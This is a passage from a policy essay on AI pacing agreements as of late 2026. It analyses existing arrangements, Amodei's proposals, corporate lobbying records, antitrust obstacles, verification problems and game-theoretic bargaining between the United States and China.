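Finally, the rule has to limit whatever the firms use to get ahead. A law that makes everyone test for a month before release removes the disadvantage of testing. But it does little for a developer that wants to slow its research, because its rivals can keep improving their next models while they test the current ones.

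### What existed by December 2026

None of the arrangements in place met all three conditions. The last row of the table is a proposal.

| Arrangement | Rivals it covers | How anyone can check | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | None yet | It asks governments to develop the tools | Nothing yet |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six American companies | Audits, with no penalties | Nothing about speed |
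| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large developers active in those states | Published safety policies and incident reports | Nothing about speed |
| EU AI Act | Any company offering a model in the EU | Regulators can demand documents and test models | Dangerous models on the European market |
| US–China talks (September 2026) | Both countries | A hotline for reporting incidents | Nothing |
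| Amodei's outline for a US law (November 2026) | American frontier companies | Evaluators working inside them | The speed of AI research |

Employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They concluded that common rules are needed and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that research deliberately. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagree about the danger could sign the letter. It started with 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, which attacks the letter, lists Amodei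 and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan observes that the Accord has no penalties. An audit can still embarrass a company, which may be enough to enforce safeguards that cost little.

State laws apply to developers whether or not they have signed anything. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 mainly require disclosure. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These laws remove the disadvantage of being the only company to disclose its problems, but companies can comply without changing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and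 keeps its own policy alongside it, and he doubts that xAI or Meta would find a risk report hard to game. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would hardly deter a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or take a model off the European market, and it can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Act applies to both Chinese and American models offered in Europe. But it doesn't limit how fast developers improve their models, and a developer can avoid many of the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe.

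The US–China talks have produced the least. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two governments planned another exchange by November. Reviewing progress that month, Amodei credited the White House with setting up the hotline and encouraging further cooperation. Neither step restricts developers, though a hotline could help two governments work out whether an accident was an attack.

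### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

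He argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

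Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the proposed agreement among companies, describes checkpoints. For example, a model that can break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass safety tests before its developer could continue. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI. Only a limit on development itself would remove the disadvantage of slowing down.

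In November Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. States could go further in most areas, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused carelessly. The proposal comes closest to meeting the three conditions within the United States, but it is not binding, and Amodei called it an early outline.

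The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead over foreign competitors allows, and would protect that lead with chip controls and measures against distillation. He would therefore address the competitive-disadvantage argument by binding American rivals to rules and, in China's case, mainly by holding the country back until an agreement is possible.

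### Who asks for rules, and who fights them

If a company takes risks because its rivals would otherwise get ahead, it should welcome a workable rule that restrains every competitor, including itself. It can still oppose a badly written bill. But if it opposes every bill and can't describe one it would accept, competition probably isn't its real reason for taking the risks.

Anthropic does fairly well by this standard. It cites its rivals to justify weaker promises, but it also supported the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Earlier in 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the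 FAA can ground an airliner. He also opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation with no federal law to replace it.

Anthropic's position on international rules is more conditional. It holds that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", so it would presumably reject a rule that bound China equally but let China pull ahead fairly. This position is coherent, but it offers China less favorable terms than Anthropic offers OpenAI.

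OpenAI's record is more mixed. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes and be able to shut those models down. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, OpenAI argued that the bill would drive engineers out of the state and that the federal government should write such rules. In its advice to the White House in March 2025, it cited competition with China and proposed relief from state laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. A company can consistently prefer one national rule to 50 state ones, but if it gets relief from state laws before Congress passes a binding federal law, it escapes the common rule.

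OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws and says it wants a national framework. He gave the money as a private donor, so the donation isn't proof of the company's position.

By the autumn of 2026 the company had changed its public position. It endorsed the employees' letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace the frontier. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk outlined no policy. Support for a particular bill that limits the pace of development and sets penalties would be much better evidence that they would accept binding rules, because agreeing with an essay commits them to nothing.

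### Do rules protect the companies in front?

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other established developers because newcomers couldn't afford to comply. The economist George Stigler argued more generally that industries tend to capture the rules meant to restrain them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

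The objection has some merit. The $25 million a year that Alexander allowed for safety testing would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 5 percent to the cost of a $500 million one. Amodei would require testing only above a threshold of computing power, so a small start-up would pay nothing, but a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would pay proportionally more than the leaders. A government could reduce this disadvantage by charging developers for testing in proportion to their size.

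A speed limit could do more to protect the leaders, depending on its form. If no company may improve its models by more than a fixed amount each year, the one in front stays in front. If the limit applies to the most capable model anyone may build, the others can catch up while the leader waits. In the pacing arrangement in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind always races and the leader does the waiting. A leading company that supported that kind of limit would be hard to accuse of protecting itself. (Applied between countries, the same limit would let China draw level, which is why Washington is unlikely to like it.)

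Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. Having a regulator choose and pay the evaluators would address this conflict of interest. Karpf's main worry, that the industry will police itself, also supports that change.

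### Why companies can't simply agree

American competition law makes a private deal risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds, including agreements between competitors to produce less, as illegal regardless of any benefits. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement this way, and that a safety justification probably wouldn't work as a defense.

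The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended such an agreement by telling a judge the AI race was too dangerous would be making much the same claim.

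Holland & Knight notes that a developer can admit evaluators without coordinating with anyone, and that a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable. Existing law partly protects some joint research. Amodei wants the government either to mediate an agreement or to waive the restrictions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies legally allowed to discuss how fast to develop could easily start discussing prices.

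Competition law is a good reason for a company not to negotiate a slowdown with its rivals in private, but it is no reason to oppose legislation, since companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

### Cheating, and rivals abroad

Inspectors can enter a data centre in their own country, but checking one in another country may mean relying on what is visible from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's suggested speed limit on self-improving AI with two Cold War agreements. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The SALT agreements, which Amodei takes as his model, limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside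 as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

The comparison suggests limiting things that inspectors can count, such as chips or large data centres. Amodei concedes that developers may find ways around such limits, for instance by getting more out of each chip. A limit may still be worth having if it lets a developer who cheats gain only two months instead of two years.

Dossier argues that nobody could verify a pact with China, so it would slow down only the United States. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, agree that verification is currently a problem. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown doesn't exist yet. He also regards a formal treaty as a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers instead expect a deadly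 accident to lead the two presidents to agree directly, and they want the means of enforcing such an agreement ready beforehand.

A law binding every American developer would still stop Anthropic and OpenAI from gaining on each other by dropping safeguards, regardless of China's position. It would use up some of the national lead, but ChinaTalk concludes that the lead is secure enough for the United States to regulate without necessarily needing an agreement. That conclusion is stronger for testing rules, which would shorten a lead of months by days, than for a long halt. The absence of a treaty with China is therefore a poor reason to have no American law, though it is a reason to limit how much the law slows development.

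### Bargaining with China

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten China with throttling to get a deal that restrains both countries. The obvious thing to throttle is China's supply of computing power. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that the United States would give up this pressure in return for a slowdown.

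A threat to cut China's chip supply could work if its government preferred a pacing agreement to racing with fewer chips. Suppose, using invented scores, that it values a year of unrestricted racing at 50, a year of racing with fewer chips at 30, and a year under the agreement at 40. It would then accept the agreement only under the threat. But if the agreement made China's second place permanent, and the government valued that at only 20, it would rather race with fewer chips.

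The United States also has to end the pressure when China agrees. If it kept the chip restrictions in place anyway, pacing might be worth only 25 to China, less than the 30 it gets from racing under the same restrictions. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while keeping export controls, so his plan gives China little reason to sign except fear of the technology. China seems to recognize this. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

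China also has to believe the threat. In December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* argued that fear of disrupted trade was reshaping American policy, and that Washington was giving China access to chips for little in return. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* complains that the administration was selling access to whoever would pay. A government that sells chips for a share of the revenue will struggle to convince anyone that it would give up the money. The restrictions on overseas computing that took effect in November 2026 make the threat more believable, but they leave the United States with fewer further restrictions to threaten.

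A signed agreement can still collapse if one side gains more by cheating than by complying. Suppose an agreement between the United States and China lasts five years, and complying is worth 40 a year to China, or 200 in total. Secretly racing is worth 60 a year until the United States discovers it and cuts off China's chip supply, after which China gets 30 a year. If discovery takes one year, cheating is worth 60 + 4 × 30 = 180, so China does better by complying. If discovery takes two years, cheating is worth 2 × 60 + 3 × 30 = 210, so China does better by cheating. The agreement is stable only if inspectors would find the violation within 20 months.

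China would need the same assurance about the United States. China has some means of retaliating. The fear of disrupted trade weakens the American threat, but it would also make Washington hesitate to break its word. If a president avoids the Senate by making a personal agreement with Xi Jinping, the next president can abandon it.

The two sides' conditions leave limited room for a bargain. If Salib is right, China won't agree to stay behind forever, and Amodei won't let it get ahead. An agreement could let China narrow the gap, or even catch up, while holding both countries to an agreed limit. American officials who believe that whoever wins AI wins everything would refuse such a deal, because they would see any narrowing of the gap as a step towards defeat.

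Evidence of danger could change China's choice without any threat. If its leaders came to believe that the risks of an uncontrolled race lowered its value to them by 15 a year, to 35, they would prefer the pacing agreement, which is worth 40. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a country that is behind stops racing when it sees a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. This one model doesn't show that chip restrictions are useless as a bargaining tool. But Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, even though sharing that data would reduce the United States' lead very little.
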